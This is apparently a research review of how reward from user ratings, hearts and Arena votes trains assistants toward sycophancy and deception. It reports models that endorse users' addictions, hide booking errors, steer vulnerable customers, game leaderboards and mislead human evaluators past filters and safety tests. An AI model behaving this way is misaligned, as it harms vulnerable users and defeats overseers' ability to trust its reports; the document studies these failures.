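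Reading conversations works better, but a small sample can miss the manipulative ones. If 2% of conversations are manipulative, a random sample of n contains none with probability 0.98^n, which is 36% for 50 conversations and 13% for 100. An auditor needs to read 149 for a 95% chance of including at least one.

This assumes that the auditor recognises manipulation every time. An auditor who misses four cases in ten has a 30% chance of finding nothing in 100 conversations, and needs 249 for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The 2% also applies only to conversations where an assistant has something harmful to endorse. If those are one conversation in twenty (an invented figure), the overall rate is 0.1%. Even an auditor who recognises every case would then find nothing in 100 conversations 90% of the time, and would need about 3,000 for the same 95% chance. Sampling only personal conversations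 with users who seem dependent would help a lot, but the favourite-colour experiment suggests that the trigger may be something nobody would think to check.

A company could instead have software read every conversation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, built detectors for a related problem, in which a business secretly instructs its chatbot to push one option and the chatbot uses a customer's distress or lack of money to do so. Detectors trained for this task were 79% accurate on test sets split evenly between manipulative and other replies, while general-purpose models acting as judges averaged at most 62%. Suppose a detector is right 79% of the time on both kinds of reply, and 2% of conversations are manipulative. In 1,000 conversations, it would flag about 16 of the 20 manipulative ones and 206 of the other 980, so only about one flag in fourteen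 would be correct.

Standard safety tests did even worse. Williams and colleagues ran three of them on their trained models. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, argument or maths solution changes when the user claims to like it, dislike it or have written it. The third measures how often at least one of 25 completions of a sentence is toxic. Higher numbers are worse in every column.

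| Training | Shift in quiz accuracy | Shift in feedback | Toxic completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.31 | 12% |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 18% |
| Therapy-talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 10% |
| Therapy-talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Booking-assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 12% |
| Action-advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 10% |
| Political-questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 15% |

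The tests detected some of the indiscriminate sycophancy in the therapy-talk and political-questions models. They missed the lies about bookings entirely, and the model that targeted 2% of users looked slightly safer than the original. The test questions come without a user profile, so they never trigger the targeted behaviour. In a discussion below their summary, the researchers guessed that adding gameable traits to the test questions would produce much worse scores. They also thought a company could afford to run cheap tests with each user's memory included, though these would probably miss some of the harm.

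The assistant's written reasoning wasn't much help either. When the researchers asked a trained model to think in a scratchpad before answering, it occasionally planned to exploit a user's need for validation, but far more often it argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one extreme test, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, and the model advised against taking it in only one of 20 attempts. Training had not included written reasoning, so it had not directly rewarded these justifications.

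### Safety training and a judge as defences

The researchers first tried mixing safety data into every round of training. They used two public collections of human preferences, with the preferred responses as good examples and the rejected ones as bad. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but didn't help much, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve test scores, as the table shows, so a company that relied on those tests would have concluded that the defence had worked. In therapy-talk, the added data cut toxic completions to a third of the original model's rate, but the assistant kept endorsing users' addictions.

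The other defence used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to read the conversations chosen for training and remove those in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried a generic instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, most visibly in therapy-talk, but no version was clearly best and none solved the problem.

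Filtering with the judge failed in two ways. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the assistant became harmful anyway. The researchers attribute this to the borderline conversations that remained, which still taught the assistant to be more indulgent. If slightly more indulgent answers keep earning better ratings, training can make the assistant more indulgent than any answer the judge let through. If this is right, removing every harmful example from a set of user ratings isn't enough, because training on the harmless ones can still make the assistant harmful.

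In booking-assistance and action-advice, the judge didn't recognise the subtler manipulation. The researchers had told it that users could not see the booking tool and that hiding errors counted as deception, but this made little difference. Filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but it then learned to talk people out of booking. When a user wanted a film festival pass but had doubts about the subtitles, it replied that subtitles can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the results, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, with each detector removing one kind of manipulation but leaving the incentive in place.

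The change also matters for slower feedback signals, because in this case the filter replaced a lie that users would mark down in a delayed rating with a nudge that they might well rate highly. A couple with a false reservation will find out when they reach the restaurant, and would report their anger if asked the next day. The film lover who stayed at home has no failed booking to report and may be grateful for the advice.

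At the talk, someone suggested training a model to identify easily swayed users and leaving their ratings out. Carroll had not tested this but thought it might be possible, since the trait that makes a user easy to sway sometimes appears in the assistant's reasoning.

### Whether real people are this easy to game

The prompts support the objection that simulated users are easier to game than people. In the overspending conversations, the instructions for a gameable user stated that this user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The researchers had written the preference in, so the assistant could discover it in training without having to persuade anyone. In the booking-assistance conversations, the assistant was told that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, which is close to a hint that it could hide errors. Gameable users approved of validation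 every time and of nothing else, whereas real people rate rarely and inconsistently. Training also teaches the assistant to satisfy any quirks of the model playing the user, and the same problem arises when simulated evaluators judge in hindsight.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only a few users to behave like this, and they give several reasons to expect that some will. Some people want validation, most give ratings before the consequences arrive, nobody sees everything an assistant does, and a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. They add in their summary that the absolute number of gameable ratings probably matters more than the share, just as a model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris.

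Large companies probably receive enough reactions from gameable users for the problem to arise in practice. If an assistant answers 100 million messages a day and users react to 0.1% of them, the rate that Han and colleagues found for hearts, the company collects 100,000 reactions. If 2% of those come from gameable users and one in twenty of that group concerns a personal matter, 100 relevant reactions arrive each day. The experiment needed only about ten thumbs-up examples per topic in each round. Real reactions are noisier, so this comparison favors the researchers' case, but the scarcity of relevant reactions wouldn't by itself protect anyone for long.

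The reply is convincing that a policy would learn to exploit gameable ratings where they exist, but it can't establish how many real users give them. Evidence from people is partial. Wen and colleagues found that real evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. This supports the booking result better than the therapy one, because those evaluators were checking facts and had no craving to indulge. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. Users' high approval of potentially disempowering Claude conversations also fits this pattern. Williams and colleagues did not run their loop with real users because of the cost and because it would have exposed vulnerable people to a model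 learning to exploit them.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) later extended part of the experiment by testing users who give bad feedback on purpose. These attackers could only react to a model's existing answers, but a small number of reactions was enough to spread false information into the answers other users received. This supports the claim that a few ratings can matter, though deliberate attackers are more consistent than people who enjoy being told what they want to hear.

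Jiang and colleagues tested whether 15 models, including several from 2026, would target vulnerable customers if the business gave them a reason to. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then told it to promote the other one. Across the nine open models, the share of replies pushing the promoted option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. The researchers also compared customers who mentioned a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. The instruction raised the rate of exploitative replies by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than those who said they knew a lot.

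In all, 12 of the 15 models used a customer's distress or money trouble in this way. They did so in response to one sentence in a prompt, whereas the original Llama model learned to target vulnerable users through training. But GPT-6.1-sol pushed the promoted option in at most 2.1% of replies, so a newer model can also largely ignore such an instruction. That result doesn't show whether it would resist as well after repeated training on thumbs ratings, which would change the model itself. Neither of these later studies repeats the original experiment on a current assistant.

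## Heart reactions as a reward at Meta AI

Meta has trained an assistant on real users' reactions and measured the result in an A/B test. Han and colleagues built three versions of Meta AI that differed only in how much weight training gave to a reward for heart reactions. Meta's comparison is better evidence of what happens when a company rewards a quick sign of approval, because OpenAI changed several things at once in its April update and Williams and colleagues had to simulate their users.

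### How a heart becomes a reward

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they are clearly positive, numerous enough at Meta's scale, and more closely linked to retention than thumbs-up ratings are. A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which 100,000 had one. They trained the reward model, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, on these examples and tested it on 5,000 later conversations. It scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

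A missing heart is weak evidence of a bad response, because most good responses don't get one either. The reward model learns whatever distinguishes messages with hearts from those without, which can be when they appear in the conversation as much as how good they are.

Han and colleagues worried about a version of this problem. In a side experiment on a public dataset of annotators' choices, they trained one reward model on pairs of responses to the same prompt and another on single responses labelled good or bad, the way hearts label them. The second was only 3% less accurate. But they had made the single responses by keeping one at random from each pair, so the conversation before a response did not help predict its label. Because that conversation strongly predicts whether a response gets a heart, the experiment could not detect the trouble this later caused.

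The reward model predicted live behaviour well. Han and colleagues took ten versions of Meta's model and compared the reward model's average score for each, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, with the change in hearts when that version was A/B tested. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is high. They concluded that Meta could use the score to block a release that would lower the heart rate. However, Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly on hearts, so training had not pushed them towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

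Meta AI then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. A helpfulness reward, fitted to expert annotators' choices between responses, had a weight of 0.7, and a safety reward had a weight of 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one.

### What the A/B test found

Each version answered at least a million prompts.

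| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rise in hearts | – | 18% | 33% |
| Actual rise in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| 95% confidence interval for the actual rise | – | 0.7% to 18.7% | 18.7% to 37.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
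| Follow-up questions | – | Roughly half the baseline | Roughly half the baseline |

The effect is small in absolute terms. A million baseline responses received about 1,000 hearts, and a million aggressive ones about 1,280. The confidence intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user can leave several hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger. This hardly matters for the aggressive version, but the moderate version's interval would include zero if it were 10% wider.

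The reward model ranked the three versions correctly but overestimated both gains. *Exploiting the predictor* would produce this overestimate, but so could chance, since both predictions fall inside the confidence intervals. Real users clearly left more hearts for the aggressive version.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by about 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because such scores have no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the average gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time. Compared with the moderate version, an annotator would prefer the baseline's response 52% of the time.

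### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" When a user typed several lines of gibberish, it said goodbye after each one. One high-scoring response to a simple greeting was to say that it had been nice chatting and wish the user a wonderful day.

The cause was in the training data. People tend to leave a heart as they close a conversation, often on a warm farewell, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Usually both the farewell and the heart were there because a contented user had finished. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and the policy learned to produce farewells whether or not the user had finished. Nie and colleagues saw the same habit with thumbs on Meta's social chatbots, and advise against using such models directly as a reward in reinforcement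 learning.

Han and colleagues don't calculate how much of the lift the farewells explain, but this report's rough estimate is about 2 of the 28 points. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, so about 2.1% of responses gained a farewell. If each of those became twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, total hearts would rise by about 2.1%. The same calculation for the moderate version gives 1.3 of its 9.7 points.

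Even that may be generous, since someone who types gibberish and gets a goodbye has little reason to send a heart. But counting "bye" also misses closings such as "take care", and the halving of follow-up questions suggests that there were many such closings. If every kind of closing doubled the chance of a heart, closings would have to replace another 28% of all responses to explain the whole lift. That seems like a lot, but Han and colleagues don't report how many responses originally ended in a question.

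Closing conversations early could also raise the heart rate without users leaving more hearts, because Meta counted hearts per message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that conversations contain ten responses on average and one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart, giving a heart rate of 0.1%. If the assistant cuts conversations to eight responses and users leave the same number of hearts, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%. Han and colleagues do not report the length of conversations in each arm or the number of hearts per user, either of which would show how much of the increase came from shorter conversations.

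### Whether the warmer tone helped anyone

Han and colleagues believe that training on hearts mainly changed the assistant's tone. A sentiment classifier rated the new responses as more positive, and the researchers noticed more cheerfulness and exclamation marks. Length barely changed. The biggest increases in hearts came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where tone matters most. These results fit their explanation, but the researchers did not test a version with the warmer tone and without the closings, so the effect of tone alone is unknown.

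Whether a warm tone that earns heart reactions counts as *swaying the judgement* depends on what the user wants. Warmth is part of the help when a lonely person wants a friendly chat, but it doesn't help someone check the dose of a medicine, and it may do harm if it makes them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

The lower helpfulness scores are some evidence against the new tone. Han and colleagues reasonably answer that expert annotators follow guidelines and may not value what ordinary users value. Meta could have settled this by asking users in each arm whether the assistant had helped them.

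*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar model. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked every weekday to versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warmer and more eager for a relationship, and others colder. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the warm versions 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones but only 0.2 points more helpful, a difference easily explained by chance. The gap in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. After a month, the researchers found no discernible effect of warmth on emotional or social health.

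If users give hearts to responses they find engaging, a company that trains on hearts is rewarding a quality that users enjoy most at the start and distinguish from usefulness. The trial is only loosely comparable to Meta AI, because the warm versions in the trial also claimed to have feelings and experiences, which goes well beyond Meta AI's use of exclamation marks. People also preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth, so a version that was too effusive might eventually get fewer hearts.

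Warmth may also make answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, on real conversations with the responses rewritten to be warmer. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Three of the models were also trained the same way on cold responses instead, and they did about as well as before or better, so the warmth itself probably caused the extra errors.

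Meta's versions may have avoided this because the helpfulness reward still favored good answers. The heart reward would not have helped, since Han and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones and considered it useful only for tone and style. They report no accuracy tests for the three versions.

### Hearts and users who come back

Part of the argument for hearts was that people who leave them are more likely to return. Han and colleagues used logistic regression to relate new Meta AI users' reactions on the first day to whether they were active between days 8 and 14. They controlled for several other factors, including how many prompts each person sent and how often they generated images.

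| First-day reaction, as a share of responses | Change in the odds of returning for each 10-point increase |
|---|---|
| Hearts | +8% |
| Thumbs-up | +5% |
| Thumbs-down | −7% |

For someone with a 50% chance of returning, an 8% increase in the odds raises that chance to 51.9%. Ten points is a large change for a reaction that most people never give.

The regression compares different people. A cheerful person with free time and a liking for chatbots will probably leave more hearts and also come back more often. Making the assistant bubblier doesn't give users more free time, so it may not bring them back more often even if it gets more hearts. Accounting for first-day prompts removes only part of this difference between people. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who broadly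 agreed that we should expect such comparisons to mislead. In one 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, statistical methods applied to ordinary user data sometimes got even the direction of a long-term effect wrong.

Optimisation adds a problem that better controls would not fix. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a proxy correlates with the true goal under some original policy, but optimising the proxy breaks the correlation and leaves the true goal worse off than before. In the original logs, a heart on a farewell marked a conversation that had gone well. If the policy inserts a farewell after a greeting, the user may politely heart it, but that heart is no longer a sign that the conversation went well. One of the workshop experts gave a similar example, in which use in the first week may predict use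 after two months until a team starts sending a notification every seven days to raise the early figure.

Most workshop participants, however, thought it rare for a change to help in the short run and hurt in the long run. Two companies that predict long-term results from correlations across users said their predictions usually led to the same launch decisions as the real outcomes. So a link between hearts and retention could be a fair guide for judging an ordinary product update, but it is a worse guide for an update trained to collect hearts.

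Even if the link between heart reactions and retention were entirely causal, the gain in retention would be tiny. The aggressive version raised the rate of heart reactions by 0.028 percentage points. By the regression's estimate, that would raise retention from 50% to about 50.005%, or one more user in 20,000, and an A/B test would need over a billion users in each arm to detect it. An assistant that dismisses people after one greeting could put off far more users than that, and this harm would be easier to measure. Han and colleagues do not report retention for the three arms, though they name it as a signal to explore in future training.

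### The case for the moderate setting

Han and colleagues regard the moderate version as a healthy balance. It gained 9.7% more hearts with a small loss of helpfulness, and they saw none of the repeated goodbyes that appeared in the aggressive version. They argue that some trade-off is unavoidable when several rewards compete for a fixed amount of optimisation, and that trying a few weights and checking the results was an effective way to limit it. They also found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated in general.

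The argument is reasonable if hearts are valuable in themselves. Most people would accept a 52-to-48 disadvantage with annotators in exchange for an assistant that users enjoy more. But the moderate version had more of the aggressive version's faults than its classification suggests. It produced about a third of the increase in hearts but over 60% of the increase in farewells. Its follow-up questions and its performance on the safety test fell by about as much. Han and colleagues classed it as free of visible reward hacking because it did not repeat itself, but this tests how conspicuous the habit was, and an assistant that merely stopped asking what else the user needs would pass.

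For future training, they suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores high on helpfulness, instead of adding the two scores. A goodbye would then be rewarded when the user is leaving but not when it answers a greeting. The rule would do less to limit a cheerful tone, because a cheerful response can easily pass the helpfulness threshold, and above it training would still reward more cheerfulness.

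## Pairwise preferences on Chatbot Arena and in tests of human judges

Meta's heart reward went wrong partly because users leave hearts as they close a conversation. A choice between two responses to the same message avoids that problem, since both responses come at the same point in the conversation. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena uses such choices to rank companies' models.

### From choices to scores

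The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds of one answer beating another depend only on the gap between their scores. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes and B beats C in 70 of 100. The gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds, so A leads B by ln(60/40) = 0.41 and B leads C by ln(70/30) = 0.85. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.85 and A's is about 1.25. Even with no votes between A and C, the model predicts that A would beat C with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.25), or 78%.

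As Liu and colleagues point out, choices determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all three scores would leave the predicted votes unchanged, so three terrible answers can get the same scores as three excellent ones.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) distinguishes two uses of the Bradley-Terry formula. A leaderboard uses it to estimate the strength of language models, each of which plays many matches. Reward modeling treats each response to each prompt as a player, which may have only one match, and tries to predict scores for responses that nobody has compared. Prediction is much harder, as Meta found when a preference model for its social chatbots overfitted.

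### What a comparison removes and what it leaves

Imagine a generous rater who gives nearly everything 8 out of 10 and a strict one who rarely goes above 5. If the generous rater sees only the worse answer and the strict one sees only the better answer, the worse answer gets the higher rating. If each of them sees both answers and picks one, their generosity no longer matters. It adds the same amount to both signals and disappears in the subtraction:

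S_A − S_B = (U_A − U_B) + (E_A − E_B).

Pairwise comparisons can cancel out changes in the public's standards in the same way. If people become harder to please, an unchanged model's average rating falls, but its share of wins against other unchanged models can stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards among Chatbot Arena's voters.

A pairwise preference still reflects the difference between the user's errors in judging the two answers, E_A − E_B. That difference can include biases most people share, such as a preference for long answers or for being told they are right. Choosing between two answers also can't penalise an omission they share, such as when both answers about a medicine leave out a dangerous interaction.

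### The Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the site as an open platform that ranks language models by the public's choices. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models and picks a winner, declares a tie or rejects both. The site hides the models' names until the visitor has voted, so a famous name can't influence the vote. The organisation behind the site was first called LMSYS, then LMArena, and is now called Arena.

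In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered a version of one of them, Maverick, in Chatbot Arena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the public version lacked the leaderboard entry's expressive, emoji-filled style. The Decoder (2025) reported that the public version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

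In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a model customised for human preference. Meta called it a chat-optimised version, one of many it was trying out. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries and that the name included the word "experimental". In a January 2026 interview covered by The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

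A gap of 30 places between two versions of Maverick is strong evidence that a company can tune a model to win blind votes, but it doesn't prove that the voters were wrong. They were real people who did prefer the experimental version's answers, so errors in a reward model can't explain the result. To show that Meta had swayed their judgement, someone would have to check whether those answers were any more useful than the public version's answers to the same prompts. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the conversations. The conversations contain long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, and the votes show which answers people liked but not which ones helped them.

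### How much style moves the rankings

The Arena's operators had already tried to separate presentation from content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz)).

For length, z is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The regression estimates the models' scores together with the coefficient γ, which measures how much voters favour length. This lowers the score of a model that wins by writing more. LMSYS included similar terms for headers, lists and bold text.

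Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and lists had the next largest, at 0.031. If LMSYS scaled these features by their standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins about 56% of the votes. Correcting for these features moved some models far up or down the ranking but left the leader in place.

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
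|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, though these raw win rates partly reflect which models write cheerfully. In the full regression, a very positive tone had a coefficient of only 0.029, against 0.238 for length. Emoji made almost no difference, so the conspicuous emoji in Meta's entry may not have won it many votes by themselves. The experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 both fell in the corrected ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

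The tone users prefer also depends on the request. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them.

These corrections can remove too much or too little. An answer may be longer because it explains the reasoning, and the regression then takes away credit that the model deserves. The regression also does not correct for traits that nobody thought to include. Agreement with a user's mistake would be hard to include because it depends on what the user believes, and LMArena instructed its tone classifier to ignore the user's messages.

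### Testing many versions in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data from two million Arena contests and found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions before releasing Llama 4. A company could publish the score of its favourite version and withhold the rest, which is best-of-N selection applied to whole models.

Part of the gain from such selection is luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the gap was within the expected statistical noise, which is true, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that chooses which score to publish can benefit from noise. If each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average.

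Singh and colleagues disagree with Arena about how large the effect is in practice. On the Arena's scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the votes. One passage of Singh and colleagues' paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while another gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Arena answers that such figures depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It calculates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

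But new votes won't remove a real difference in appeal. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, both finalists in its developers' own tests. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Votes reflect length and cheerfulness as well as usefulness, so a company that picks the winner from 27 versions will tend to pick a long-winded and cheerful one. Arena argues that helping companies find their best version is good, which would be true if votes measured only usefulness.

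Companies can also train on the Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a training mix from 0 to 70%, their model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little. Arena points out that ArenaHard uses a language model to predict voters' preferences, so the experiment doesn't show how much the voters themselves would favor the trained model. Several of the researchers have a stake in the dispute because they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

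Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to ban withdrawing scores and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena instead planned to state explicitly that every company may test several versions. If a company tests more than ten at once, Arena said it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive after release. The researchers still criticized private testing when they presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, later in 2025.

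### Whether people choose sycophantic answers

A preference for style is fairly harmless compared with a preference for agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed existing preference data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

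*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisits this explanation using Chatbot Arena votes and two other preference datasets, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim was valid. The responses people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Preferring an answer that agrees with a true statement doesn't reward sycophancy, so counting every agreement as sycophancy overstates the problem.

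The newer result is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favoured agreement with a mistake on only a minority of questions. It may also help explain why Anthropic's preference model neither clearly raised nor lowered Claude's rate of disempowering answers. But a policy can learn to respond differently to different prompts, as the simulated therapy chatbot did with different users. If validation wins votes on some personal questions and loses them on factual ones, training can make the assistant more sycophantic on those personal questions even while its average level of sycophancy looks acceptable.

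### Judging answers that are right or wrong

Arena voters choose whichever answer they like better, so it is hard to call any one vote mistaken. Wen and colleagues instead tested human judges on tasks with correct answers. They trained Llama-2-7B to answer two-option questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. They hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computing and engineering students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code. Judges were paid more for correct judgements.

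The evaluators judged whether a single output was correct rather than comparing two. Only one of the training rewards, a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena choices, used comparisons. Another reward model for the same questions was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments, made without a time limit. For programs, the reward depended on whether the code passed two simple tests, which imitated how students checked code.

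| What training rewarded | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: predicted Arena choice | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions: predicted untimed judgement | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

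Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Random guessing between two options is wrong half the time, and the evaluators in the second row ended up being wrong more often than that.

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so students relied more on running tests, and its wrong programs often passed the tests the students improvised. A detection method that worked almost perfectly on a model with deliberately planted flaws did little better than chance on these programs. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

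The models in the experiment are now outdated. The 2026 analysis of preference data looks at choices people had already made, and Jiang and colleagues tested newer models by instructing them to promote an option. Neither result shows whether training a current model on human judgements would still make its errors harder to spot.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Wen and colleagues' readers could see the whole passage but had little time. People who use an assistant that runs commands or searches the web may never see the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an evaluator who compares two logs of an assistant's work, estimates how well each job went and tends to choose the one that seems to have gone better. The evaluator's only limitation is that the logs are incomplete.

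In their simplest example, an assistant installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10, while a failed attempt to install CUDA subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but the user dislikes a hidden failure r points more than a visible one. Suppose r is 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time.

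The evaluator can see that a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the assistant had stopped there. If the evaluator considers both explanations equally likely, one worth 1 and the other −5, the log appears to be worth −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| After installing the driver, the assistant | True average value | Average value as the evaluator sees it |
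|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, although showing them is better for the user. This holds as long as the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/(5 + r) when the log shows no errors. With r = 1, the evaluator would have to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before training favoured showing errors.

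But suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose that CUDA installs only one time in ten, so the assistant should stop after the driver, and that the evaluator is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the evaluator. Trying CUDA with errors visible both is and looks worth −2.5, so training favours the attempt, which will probably fail, because it leaves evidence in the log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In another example, the assistant fills the log with details the user doesn't want to read, to prove that an installation worked.

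Lang and colleagues prove that these failures are general. If each event always produces the same log entry, and training on unlimited comparisons favours a worse policy over the best one, then the favoured policy must make people overrate it more than they overrate the best one, or sacrifice real value to avoid being underrated, or both. More votes can't solve this, since the proof assumes an unlimited number. The example is artificial and its evaluator is an equation, but Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to do much the same thing, hiding an error message that its simulated users couldn't see.

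### Whether experts or more time would help

Wen and colleagues' results only partly support finding better judges or giving them more time. One of their reward models learned from untimed judgements, yet the model trained with it still misled people who had three minutes. Students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes.

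However, the answer key for the passages also came from people, in panels of three to five readers with no time limit. Rewarding answers that matched this key worked much better than rewarding predicted human approval. Several people working out an answer from the passage may be harder to mislead than one person judging an argument for an answer. The key also removes the need for a reward model, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding that model's errors.

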